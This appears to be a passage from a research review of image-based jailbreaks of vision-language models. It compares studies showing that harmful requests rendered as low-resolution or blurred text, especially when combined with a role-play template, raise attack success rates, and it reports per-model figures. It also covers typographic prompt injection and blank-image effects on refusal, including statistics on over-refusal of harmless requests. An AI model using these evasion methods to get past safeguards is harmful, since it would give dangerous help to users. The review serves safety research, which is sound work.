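| 45 DPI | 5.6 px | 92.3% | 30.1% | 79.6% | 31.7% | 92.4% | 67.4% |
| 60 DPI | 7.5 px | 92.0% | 42.9% | 84.9% | 32.5% | 95.4% | 66.0% |
| 90 DPI | 11.3 px | 94.5% | 36.1% | 92.2% | 12.7% | 96.5% | 66.9% |
| 120 DPI | 15.0 px | 97.1% | 11.4% | 95.6% | 12.1% | 98.1% | 50.9% |
| 150 DPI | 18.8 px | 99.3% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 4.9% | 99.2% | 37.1% |
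| 200 DPI | 25.0 px | 99.3% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 2.3% | 99.3% | 35.5% |
| 300 DPI | 37.5 px | 99.4% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Typed text | – | – | 0.0% | – | 12.7% | – | 31.4% |

Song and colleagues divide the results into three ranges. At 30 DPI and below, the models do little harm because they can't read most of the text. From 45 to 150 DPI, they can read most of it and give harmful help more often. At 200 DPI and above, they read almost everything and refuse more often than in the middle range.

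Claude Sonnet 4.5 read slightly less at 60 DPI than at 300 DPI, yet its ASR rose from 0% to 42.9%. Safety by failure can explain a fall in ASR but not easily a rise. If the model rarely gave harmful help with requests it had not understood, it must have complied with a larger share of the requests it did understand.

The models copied over 99% of the characters at 300 DPI, which also shows that they did not refuse to transcribe harmful text. Illegible text therefore doesn't explain Claude's ASR of 0% on clear images. Song and colleagues do not report refusal rates, however, so some of Claude's replies may have been harmless without being refusals.

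The other seven models show how much the pattern varies.

| Model | Typed ASR | Peak image ASR | Resolution at peak | Characters copied at peak | ASR at 300 DPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 60 DPI | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 60 DPI | 77.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 66.7% | 90 DPI | 97.2% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 70.3% | 45 DPI | 91.0% | 44.5% |
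| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.7% | 86.2% | 60 DPI | 96.0% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 150 DPI | 99.5% | 48.1% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 95.0% | 150 DPI | 99.7% | 90.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 fit the three ranges well. GLM-4.5V does not become safe again at high resolution, since its ASR at 300 DPI is twice its ASR on typed prompts. Intern-S1 complied with about 90% of prompts even when they were typed, so its compliance could not rise much further.

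The point where the illegible range begins also differs between models. At 30 DPI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.5V and Qwen3-VL-32B each copied 52–54% of characters, but their ASRs were 0.3%, 0% and 24.7%, respectively. GPT-4.1's ASR was almost as high at 30 DPI as at its peak. Some models can therefore still give harmful help when they copy only about half of an image's characters.

Nearly all the published rates for GLM-4.5V and Intern-S1 are multiples of 1/120, which suggests that these models were tested on about 120 prompts rather than all 770. With 120 prompts, the margin of error around GLM-4.5V's peak is about eight percentage points either way, compared with about three and a half for a model tested on all 770.

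### Were the peaks chosen after the fact?

Song and colleagues compare each model's attack success rate (ASR) on typed prompts with its highest ASR across nine resolutions. Picking the highest of several noisy results exaggerates the effect. If resolution made no difference and each result had a standard error of 1.8 points, the largest possible for 770 prompts, the highest of nine would exceed the true rate by about 2.7 points on average (1.5 × 1.8).

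That is small compared with most of the rises, but it matters more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its ASR was 52.7% at 120 DPI, 57.5% at 150 DPI and 49.2% at 200 DPI, so part of the peak at 150 DPI may be chance.

Testing every model at the same resolution largely avoids the inflation that comes from picking each model's peak. At 60 DPI, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 57.1% across the ten models, compared with 32.9% at 300 DPI and 30.9% for typed text. The average of the models' individual peaks was 60.6%, only 3.5 points higher than the average at 60 DPI. Nine of the ten models had a higher ASR at 60 DPI than at 300 DPI. The exception was GLM-4.5V, whose ASR was 43.3% at 60 DPI and 58.3% at 300 DPI, although it copied 95.0% of characters at the lower resolution.

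The effect also appeared in Chinese. At 300 DPI, the ASR was about 18% for both models. In the range where they were most vulnerable, it was 21.0 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 26.7 points higher for Qwen3-VL.

### Blur, noise and covered text

Song and colleagues then degraded the images in six other ways and tested Doubao and Qwen3-VL.

| Change to the image | Doubao | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.5% | 8.1% |
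| Blur | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Covered patches | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| Pixelation | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Geometric distortion | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Lines and grids over the text | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Noise | 9.5% | 12.9% |

The paper concludes that all these changes weaken refusals. Blur had by far the largest effect, which makes sense because it removes fine detail, as shrinking an image does. The other changes raised the attack success rate by 4 to 10 points.

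Those smaller rises are uncertain because the baseline differs between tests. Qwen3-VL's ASR on clean images is 8.1% here but 35.1% at 300 DPI in the resolution test. Compared with 35.1%, every change except blur would have lowered its ASR. Doubao's baseline of 3.5% is the same as its ASR on clear images without the role-play template, so the two tests may have used different prompts. If the blurred images used the template and the baseline images did not, some of the rise attributed to blur would come from the template.

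The results also don't include transcription accuracy for each type of change. In the earlier tests of OCR and reasoning, pixelation reduced accuracy far more than noise did. A model might therefore refuse fewer of the pixelated requests it can read but still have a low ASR because it can read so few of them. The researchers used several strengths but published only one ASR for each type of change, so it is unclear whether any type produced a peak like the one for resolution.

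### The role-play template accounts for much of the effect

Without the template, lowering the resolution had a much smaller effect.

| Input | Doubao, plain request | Doubao, role play | Qwen3-VL, plain request | Qwen3-VL, role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.0% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Image, 300 DPI | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 35.1% |
| Image, at the model's peak resolution | 9.2% | 47.1% | 11.7% | 67.4% |

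On plain requests, lowering the resolution raised the ASR by 5.7 points for Doubao and 8.6 points for Qwen3-VL. With role play, the increases were 41.9 and 32.3 points. These results suggest that some of the effect remains without the role-play template, but most of it depends on combining role play with low resolution. This is a weaker claim than that of Song and colleagues, who describe the vulnerability as independent of the template.

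The low ASR for plain requests in clear images is consistent with *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, in which models refused 61–100% of rendered harmful text when the typed prompt was neutral.

The interaction may occur because low resolution makes the jailbreak itself harder to recognise. Developers train models on known role-play attacks, mostly as typed text. A model might spot the familiar pattern in a clear image but miss it in a blurred one, while still understanding what the prompt asks for. Rendering harmless role-play prompts at the same resolutions would help test this. If the model refuses them in clear images but answers them in blurred ones, it is probably reacting to the role play itself.

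The resolution test included only harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether low resolution lowers a model's refusal threshold for all requests or leaves the model unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing harmless prompts as well would help distinguish these two effects.

### The cognitive overload hypothesis

Song and colleagues propose that their results come from what they call cognitive overload, in which deciphering blurred text uses attention that the model would otherwise use to check for harm. They compare the model to a person working out a pun, who may be so busy sounding out the words that they grasp the meaning late.

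The analogy is flawed because a standard language model performs the same sequence of operations on each image vector whether the letters are sharp or blurred. A difficult word doesn't take longer to process or use up a limited supply of computation. The hypothesis needs to be more specific. For example, the model may identify blurred words in later layers, too late for the layers that normally trigger refusal. Layer-by-layer measurements by Song and colleagues support this version.

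They also tested whether low resolution had its effect simply because a smaller image produces fewer tokens, which gives the model less computation to work with. They added blank padding to the low-resolution images until they matched the 300-DPI images in size. The number of tokens rose about tenfold for Doubao and eightfold for Qwen3-VL, but the attack success rate barely changed, which ruled out this explanation.

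| Images | Doubao | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 47.1% | 67.4% |
| Low resolution, padded | 42.1% | 69.4% |
| 300 DPI | 4.7% | 35.1% |

The padding test shows that the blurred text matters more than the number of tokens. It does not show that the text overloads the model, because any explanation based on how the letters look predicts the same result.

#### Misread harmful words

A model might misread the few words that make a request harmful while reading the rest correctly. At its peak, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied 89.2% of words correctly, but this average mostly reflects the role-play text in each prompt, which is much longer than the request it surrounds.

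PaddleOCR, a conventional OCR program, read only 67.7% of characters correctly at the resolutions where the VLMs were most vulnerable. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the text was still legible. The result also suggests that some of the VLMs' higher accuracy came from guessing, although VLMs may simply be better at reading blurred text.

Misreading alone does not fully explain the results. A model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one should give a harmless answer, which the judges should not count as a success. To give harmful help, the model must have recovered enough of the request's harmful meaning, perhaps while writing its answer, after the point where it would normally have refused.

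Misreading is also an unlikely explanation for the change in ASR between resolutions at which the model copies text accurately. Qwen3-VL-32B copied 99.1% of words at 150 DPI and 99.7% at 300 DPI, but its ASR was 67.0% at 150 DPI and 46.4% at 300 DPI. The difference in accuracy is less than one word in a 100-word prompt. The extra errors at 150 DPI would have to fall on the critical words very often to explain a gap of more than 20 points in ASR.

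#### Transcription in a separate call

The transcription scores are averages from separate calls, so they don't show how accurately Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed the prompts it complied with at 60 DPI.

The scoring method adds more uncertainty. Song and colleagues counted mismatches by comparing the two strings directly. If they did not align the strings first, a single missing letter would make every later letter count as an error, and the scores would understate how much the models read.

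Song and colleagues could check both points with their existing data. They could match each transcription to its prompt, select the prompts whose important words the model copied correctly, and compare the ASR on those prompts at 60 and 300 DPI. If the gap remained, misreading would be an unlikely cause.

#### Inputs that safety training did not cover

Models may also refuse less often because their safety training included few harmful requests in blurred images. They would have learned to read such images from other data, but not to refuse harmful requests in them.

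Nguyen and Lin's *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found a similar gap without using images. They compressed whole typed requests into a small set of vectors, using encoders trained to preserve the content of text but given no safety training. The language model then answered from the vectors alone. On 156 harmful requests, the refusal rate of Mistral-7B (version 0.2) fell from 62.8% to 10.9%. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, which used a different encoder, fell from 96.2% to 36.5%. Neither model refused any harmless requests, with or without compression.

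On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, Mistral-7B's refusal rate also fell, from 57.5% to 16.5%. Nguyen and Lin restored refusals almost to their original level by adjusting the compressed vectors, without retraining the language model. This suggests that the model had the capacity to read and check the request at the same time, since otherwise the adjustment should not have been enough.

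Nguyen and Lin's experiment shows that a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it when the input takes an unfamiliar form, but not that low-resolution images work the same way. They measured refusals, not harmful help, so some of the replies that replaced refusals may have been useless.

Song and colleagues reject the idea that low-resolution images are unfamiliar to the model, because its internal representations of them overlap with those of clear images. But the model may have learned to read such images without encountering them in safety training. This explanation fits their results at least as well as cognitive overload does, and it doesn't assume any competition for attention. The late signs of harm in their layer-by-layer measurements fit both explanations.

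### Why the Cisco results point the other way

Balakrishnan and colleagues used type from 6 to 28 pixels high, which for 9-point type corresponds to resolutions of 48 to 224 DPI. This covers most of the range in which Song and colleagues found the peak. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results for that model can be compared directly.

| Song and colleagues, type size | Claude's ASR | Cisco study, nearest type size | Claude's ASR |
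|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 px | 30.1% | 6 px | 1.2% |
| 7.5 px | 42.9% | 8 px | 10.5% |
| 11.3 px | 36.1% | 12 px | 18.8% |
| 18.8 px | 0.1% | 18 px | 17.8% |
| 25.0 px | 0.1% | 24 px | 16.7% |
| Typed text | 0.0% | Typed text | 46.6% |

Size alone cannot explain the conflict, because the same model behaved very differently at nearly the same sizes. The blur tests also conflict at similar blur levels. Cisco's heavy blur had a standard deviation equal to 25% of the type size, and the blur in Song and colleagues' tests ranged from 19% to 37%. Heavy blur lowered the attack success rate in Cisco's study and raised it in Song and colleagues' tests, though the models were different.

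The Cisco results do show a small version of the peak. Claude's ASR was 21.6% at 10 pixels and averaged 17.8% at larger sizes. This difference of about four points is closer to what Song and colleagues found for plain requests than for requests with role play.

#### Prompts and typed baselines

The prompts are the most likely reason for the difference. Song and colleagues used one role-play template throughout, and Claude never complied with it in typed text or at 300 DPI. The Cisco prompts included several kinds of jailbreak, which worked on Claude 46.6% of the time when typed. Some relied on near-random strings of characters, which lost most of their effect on Claude when shown in images.

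In the Cisco study, Claude gave harmful help on only 16–18% of prompts at 20 pixels, so low resolution could have led it to help with many more, but it evidently did so for few. Low resolution may therefore weaken refusals mainly for certain templates, including the one that Song and colleagues chose.

Typed text is an imperfect baseline in both studies. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that a blank image changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 settings, so a clear image of the same prompt is a better baseline for the effect of resolution.

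#### Canvas

The Cisco images were always 1,024 pixels square, so small type left most of the image blank. Song and colleagues cropped their images to the text. Their padding test suggests that blank space has little effect on Doubao or Qwen3-VL, but they did not run it on Claude.

Blank space can matter for other models. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of padding and borders, Gemma-3-4B's ASR was 19 points higher for the version with more white space. An effect in this direction would not explain the low ASR for small type in the Cisco study, although the result comes from one model and a different kind of image.

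The two teams also rendered small letters with different software, which may have smoothed the letters' edges differently. At 6 pixels, such differences could determine whether a letter is legible. Claude copied 92.3% of characters from Song and colleagues' 5.6-pixel type, but nobody has published its accuracy on Cisco's 6-pixel type.

#### Provider filters

Balakrishnan and colleagues turned off the provider's guardrails, but Song and colleagues accessed the proprietary models through the developers' official services, where filters may have been running. A filter that reads images could block harmful requests in clear type and miss them in blurred type. The main model, which is often better at reading than the filter, would then receive the blurred requests and answer some of them. This would produce the same three ranges even if the model's own refusals never changed.

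Filters are less likely to explain the results for open models such as Qwen3-VL-32B, because researchers can run these models themselves. Qwen3-VL-32B's attack success rate nearly doubled when the resolution fell from 300 to 60 DPI. For Claude and GPT-4.1, it is unclear from the published results whether the models became less likely to refuse or a filter failed to read the text.

#### Judges

Both studies used broad definitions of harmful help, but the Cisco judge was a single model that received the harmful intent along with the reply. Chen and colleagues found that judges typically differed by about 10 points on the same replies, and by up to 18. Such differences could change the height of a curve or hide a small peak like Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but they are too small to turn Claude's 42.9% at 7.5 pixels into 0%.

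### A shared experiment

One team could resolve most of the conflict by testing both sets of prompts in the same way. The team would give each prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model such as Qwen3-VL-32B, both as typed text and as images with type from 4 to 38 pixels high. Each image would be tested both cropped and on a 1,024-pixel square. The team would keep the typed instruction and the judges the same, and use harmless role-play prompts to check whether the refusal threshold had moved.

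The models would also transcribe every image, and the researchers would score the harmful words separately. They would then submit each transcription, errors included, as a new typed request. Liu and colleagues similarly gave Qwen3-VL-8B typed OCR transcripts of documents with hidden commands. Correcting the errors in the transcribed commands raised the share the model followed by only about three percentage points, which is further evidence that misread characters were not the main reason it ignored the commands in images.

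| Result of the shared experiment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Low resolution raises the ASR for role-play prompts but not for the Cisco prompts | The choice of prompts |
| It raises the ASR only on cropped images | The canvas |
| It raises the ASR only when the provider's filters are on | A filter that cannot read blurred text |
| The model complies with the blurred image and with its typed transcription | Misread words |
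| The model complies with the blurred image but refuses its typed transcription | The form of the input |

The last result would fit both cognitive overload and a gap in safety training. To separate them, researchers could train an open model to refuse harmful requests in low-resolution images, then test it on requests and types of blur that were not in its training. If its refusals recovered and its reading stayed as accurate, a gap in training would be the better explanation. If it could refuse more only by reading less accurately, that would be evidence that the two tasks compete.

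## Experiments on handwriting, lettering style and layout

Song's team and the Cisco team both used plain sans-serif type, so their results don't show whether models treat a handwritten or decorated request differently. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, which researchers at the Japanese company SB Intuitions published in August 2026, is one of the few refusal studies to vary the lettering.

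### Three lettering styles

The researchers began with 1,873 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench, removed poor-quality ones, and kept the 472 that at least eight of their ten open models refused when given as typed text. They paired each request with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the request itself in plain, handwritten or poster lettering.

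Each image condition came with three typed prompts: the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral prompt about the activity in the image. This gave 24 combinations and about 11,300 replies per model, which GPT-4o labelled as refusals or compliance.

The plain version used black 20-point type on a white 512-pixel square, which should be large enough for these models to read. The paper describes the other two versions only as a handwritten script and a poster style. The handwriting is computer-rendered, so it is probably far easier for models to read than real handwriting.

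The table shows refusal rates when the typed prompt was the harmful request. The averages here and in the next table are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Ordinary photo | Plain lettering | Handwritten | Poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.2% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99.3% | 88.1% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.2% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
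| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Average of ten models | 95.0% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 90.9% |

The three styles differ by at most four percentage points for any model. This could be chance, because with 472 requests, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

Even a precise result would reveal little about handwriting, because the model also receives the harmful request as typed text. It can refuse without reading the image, so the rates could be just as close if the handwriting were illegible.

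All ten models refused less often when the image repeated the typed request than when it was an ordinary photo. Misreading can't explain this, because the typed request was always legible. Repeating the request may weaken refusal, or an irrelevant photo may give the model another reason to decline. The study had no images of harmless text, so it's unclear whether the harmful words mattered or any writing would have had the same effect.

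### Harmless questions beside harmful text

When the typed question is harmless, any harmful content comes from the image. The researchers count refusals here as over-refusal because the user asked for nothing harmful.

| Model | Ordinary photo | Plain lettering | Handwritten | Poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.3% | 19.4% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.2% | 32.1% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
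| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.1% | 59.9% | 54.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.8% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Average of ten models | 13.9% | 29.2% | 27.1% | 22.3% |

Every model refused less often with poster lettering than with plain lettering, by 0.9 to 18.5 points. Handwriting had no consistent effect. It lowered the refusal rate for seven models and raised it for three, and only Gemma's rate changed by more than six points.

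Gemma may have read less of the poster text, or read it but treated it as irrelevant to the question. The researchers did not measure transcription accuracy, so the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the refusals also had nothing to do with harmful words. Gemma refused more harmless questions when they came with an ordinary photo than when they came with a harmful request in poster lettering. It may have refused some questions because the photo did not match them.

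The paper attributes the higher refusal rates for written requests to models reading the harmful words. This explanation fits Qwen3-VL-32B, whose refusal rate rose from 8.8% with a photo to 54.5% with plain lettering, but not Qwen3.5-9B, which refused about equally often in both cases.

### The most useful comparison is missing

The neutral prompt is a better test because the model can find the harmful request only in the image. With plain lettering, refusal rates ranged from 61.7% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 100% for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B can therefore probably read these images, so its low refusal rate on harmless questions suggests that it ignored the text when the question was about something else.

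All ten models refused written requests more often than harmful pictures, which they refused at rates from 10.4% to 93.4%. The paper reports neutral-prompt results only for plain lettering, although the benchmark also includes handwritten and poster versions. Neutral-prompt results for those versions would allow the most direct comparison of lettering styles.

Those results would still need a check that the models can transcribe the text. The judge's instructions count generic non-answers as refusals, which could include a reply that the image is illegible or shows only text. If handwriting were harder to read, the recorded refusal rate could rise even if no safeguard was triggered. The choice of requests may also hide an effect of lettering, because every model already refused most of them as typed text. Borderline requests would leave more room for lettering to change the refusal rate.

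The other direct evidence comes from an early 50-question test by Gong and colleagues, in which handwriting sharply lowered one model's attack success rate (ASR), possibly because the model could not read it. There is therefore little evidence on whether handwriting changes refusal, and even less on requests written with a real pen.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Making MLLMs Blind* that models used to moderate images often miss harmful text in unusual lettering, partly because they cannot read it.

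### Handwritten notes beside objects

Tests of object labelling provide more evidence on real handwriting, but they measure whether a nearby note makes a model mislabel an object, such as calling a clock a taxi. They do not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photos of hundreds of kinds of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people wrote the notes and took the photos, using different phones in different places. Each photo had two edited versions, one with the word covered and one with it retyped in a standard font. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The table shows how often they chose the object's name.

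| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Word in a font |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Handwriting misled the 12 VLMs tested slightly more than the font did. Their accuracy averaged 72.0% with handwriting and 74.4% with the font. The font had the larger effect on 99 other models, which match images to labels without a language model, as CLIP does. It lowered their accuracy by about 36 points, compared with about 26 for handwriting.

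Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that words added digitally are a good substitute for handwritten ones. That conclusion is reasonable for averages, but less so for individual images. For the average VLM, the two versions had the same outcome on 942 of the 1,162 photos (81%), and only one version misled the model on the rest.

These results also provide little evidence about longer handwritten requests. A single word on a note leaves few chances for error, but even the best system in Guo and colleagues' handwriting tests misread more than a quarter of English words.

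When the model gives a correct label, it may have read the note and ignored it, or it may have been unable to read it. A harmless reply to a harmful request is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4o probably read most of the notes, but asking it to copy out the words would check this directly.

### Size, colour and opacity

An earlier study, *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), varied the misleading word more systematically. The researchers printed words on photographs in sizes from 3 to 15 pixels, at several opacities, in more than 20 colours and in 16 positions. They tested two early VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

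Larger and more opaque words misled the models more, but words only 6 pixels high still lowered accuracy by 11 points, and words at 20% opacity lowered it by 16.6 points. Words reduced accuracy substantially in every colour and position tested.

With 15-pixel white words at full opacity, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at naming objects fell from 97.8% to 35.6%, and InstructBLIP's fell to 66.4%. Across all four tasks (objects, colours, counting and commonsense questions), LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by about 42 points. This result is probably the source of the 42% figure that Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute to SCAM, whose own results include larger drops.

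Visible text misled these models more because they could read it and gave it too much weight. In a refusal test, greater visibility could have the opposite effect, since a model that reads a request more clearly is more likely to recognise that it is harmful. The labelling results therefore help show which text a model detects, but they cannot predict whether it will refuse.

In a follow-up study, *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used printed instructions instead of single words. Each photo carried an instruction to answer a question with a specified word, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model's answer matched that word exactly. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the success rate rose from 52.3% with 8-point type to 90.5% with 20-point type. Raising the text's opacity from 25% to 100% increased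 the rate from 49.0% to 90.3%.

Many smaller models could copy out the instructions accurately but almost never followed them. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with commands hidden in documents.

The required word also affected how often GPT-4o followed the instruction in the image. It answered "unknown" in 76.5% of cases when told to, but answered "suicide" in only 0.5%. The lettering and the form of the instruction were the same, so legibility is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-4o may have avoided "suicide" because of its safety training, or because the word was a less plausible answer to the question. The researchers did not classify the other replies, so the figures don't show how often it refused.

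### Whole and divided requests

Layout is a separate variable from lettering. The same words in the same typeface can appear entirely in an image, be split between an image and typed text, or appear among other texts on a page.

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested the first two arrangements with requests from *MM-SafetyBench*. They compared four standard versions of each request with versions that put the whole instruction in the image. The tests covered three open models and 13 harm scenarios, for a total of 156 comparisons. The table shows the average change in ASR when the instruction moved into the image. The second and fourth rows are calculated from the published results for each scenario.

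| Original version | Change in ASR |
|---|---|
| Typed request, no image | +11.6 points |
| Key phrase written in the image, the rest typed | +5.5 points |
| Generated picture, the rest typed | +5.0 points |
| Generated picture and key phrase, the rest typed | +5.9 points |

The ASR rose in 126 of the 156 comparisons, by an average of 7.0 points overall. The average rise was 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 7.9 for InternVL3-38B and 9.3 for LLaVA-1.6-34B.

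The second row is the cleanest test of layout, because both versions had writing in the image. The 11.6-point rise in the first row also includes the effect of adding an image, and even a blank image can change how readily a model refuses. That rise averaged about 20 points for requests for legal, financial and health advice and questions about government decisions, compared with about 8 points for the other nine scenarios.

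The scores for generated pictures warrant more caution. For illegal activity, Qwen's ASR was 77.3% with a generated picture and no key phrase, but 3.1% with the key phrase written in the image. A picture conveys a specific crime less clearly than words do, so the model may often have answered a vaguer and less harmful question. If the judge counted those answers as successful attacks, some of the 77.3% reflects misunderstood requests rather than harmful help.

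When the whole instruction was in the image, results also depended on how the original request was arranged. On illegal activity, LLaVA's ASR was 10.3% when the original was an ordinary typed request and 43.3% when it had a separate key phrase. Wording or arrangement can therefore matter more than whether the last part of a request is typed.

Misreading is unlikely to explain why the ASR generally rose. Lee and colleagues asked smaller models from the same three families to transcribe images of ordinary factual passages, and their transcriptions were nearly identical to the original text. But they did not run this check on the harmful requests or on the larger models in the safety test.

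### Order, position and emphasis

The order of the image and the typed text can also change a model's answer. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 13 models two passages, one typed and one in an image, that supported different wrong answers to a factual question. When they reversed the order, eight models switched which format they favoured on one dataset, and six did on a second. Many of the open models tended to favour whichever passage came last.

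This experiment measured which passage a model believed, not whether it refused a request, but it gives safety researchers a reason to keep the order of image and text fixed. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, for example, placed the image after the typed request in 19 settings and before it in the other three, so order could account for some of the differences between models.

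Emphasising particular words had a larger effect than changing the overall appearance. When Lee and colleagues coloured all the text red or gave the whole image a yellow background, the models' preferences changed little. Applying the same colours only to the words containing the answer changed the preferences much more. Varying the font size from 24 to 32 pixels or the text width from 600 to 1,000 pixels also made little difference, but the text was easy to read at all of these settings.

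The position of an instruction within an image affects how often some models follow it. When Cheng and colleagues tested printed instructions in four positions, LLaVA-1.6-72B followed 35.0% to 68.8% of them, depending on the position. Ovis2-34B had its lowest rate, 14.3%, in the position where LLaVA had its highest, so no single position made every model more likely to comply.

### Lists and crowded pages

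Few controlled tests have measured how lists, crowded pages or several texts in one image affect refusal. *Text2VLM* puts every key phrase in a numbered list, so it cannot show whether models respond differently to a list than to a sentence. Gong and colleagues changed the wording of requests along with their layout, so their results cannot isolate the effect of layout either.

Reading tests suggest that extra text in an image could affect the attack success rate (ASR). İncidelen and colleagues found that, at the larger image size, models almost never read soft shaded words beneath sharp outlines, and suggest that watermarks, stamps and archival documents could cause similar problems. A model might therefore miss a request beneath a stamp, or read it but overlook it among harmless text. Either would lower the ASR without a refusal.

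A controlled test would present each request as a sentence, as a list and as one paragraph on a crowded page, keeping the words and type size the same. It would also need harmless requests in the same layouts and a transcription of each image. On the crowded page, the request would be scored separately from the text around it.

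## Refusal when the image carries no text

A study of embedded text needs a blank image as a control, because attaching any image can change how readily a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* measured this effect by attaching a plain white image to typed requests.

The researchers tested 17 open models from nine families, running five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The requests came from OR-Bench, a public collection, and none mentioned an image. Of these, 1,319 were harmless but sounded risky, and 655 were harmful. A separate open model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

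### Two measures in place of one refusal rate

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising harm, or it may refuse more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these possibilities with signal detection theory, which needs refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers who studied blank images used the same method.

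Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. The theory assumes each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses when that evidence exceeds a threshold. The separation, d', is the distance between the average evidence from harmful requests and the average from harmless ones. The refusal threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, so a lower *c* means the model refuses more readily.

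Qwen3-VL-2B shows how the two measures work.

| | Typed request only | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, H | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| z(H) | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| Harmless requests refused, F | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| z(F) | −0.25 | 0.65 |
| Separation, d' | 1.54 | 1.21 |
| Refusal threshold, c | −0.52 | −1.25 |

Refusals rose by 6.7 percentage points for harmful requests and by 34 points for harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would show just the first increase, which would look like an improvement in safety. The threshold fell by 0.73, so the model became much more cautious overall. Separation also fell, so the model was worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If only the threshold had changed, the model would have refused 97.8% of the harmful requests and 68.4% of the harmless ones.

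### Stricter in some models, looser in others

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The table shows eight of the settings. A positive shift means the model refused more.

| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in d' | Harmful requests refused, typed → blank image | Harmless requests refused, typed → blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
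| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | +0.02 | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.11 (not clear) | +0.09 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% |
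| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% |

These shifts are unlikely to be due to chance or a quirk of the judge. Sixteen of the 17 remained clear after correcting for 22 comparisons. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of replies, and the shifts measured by the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99).

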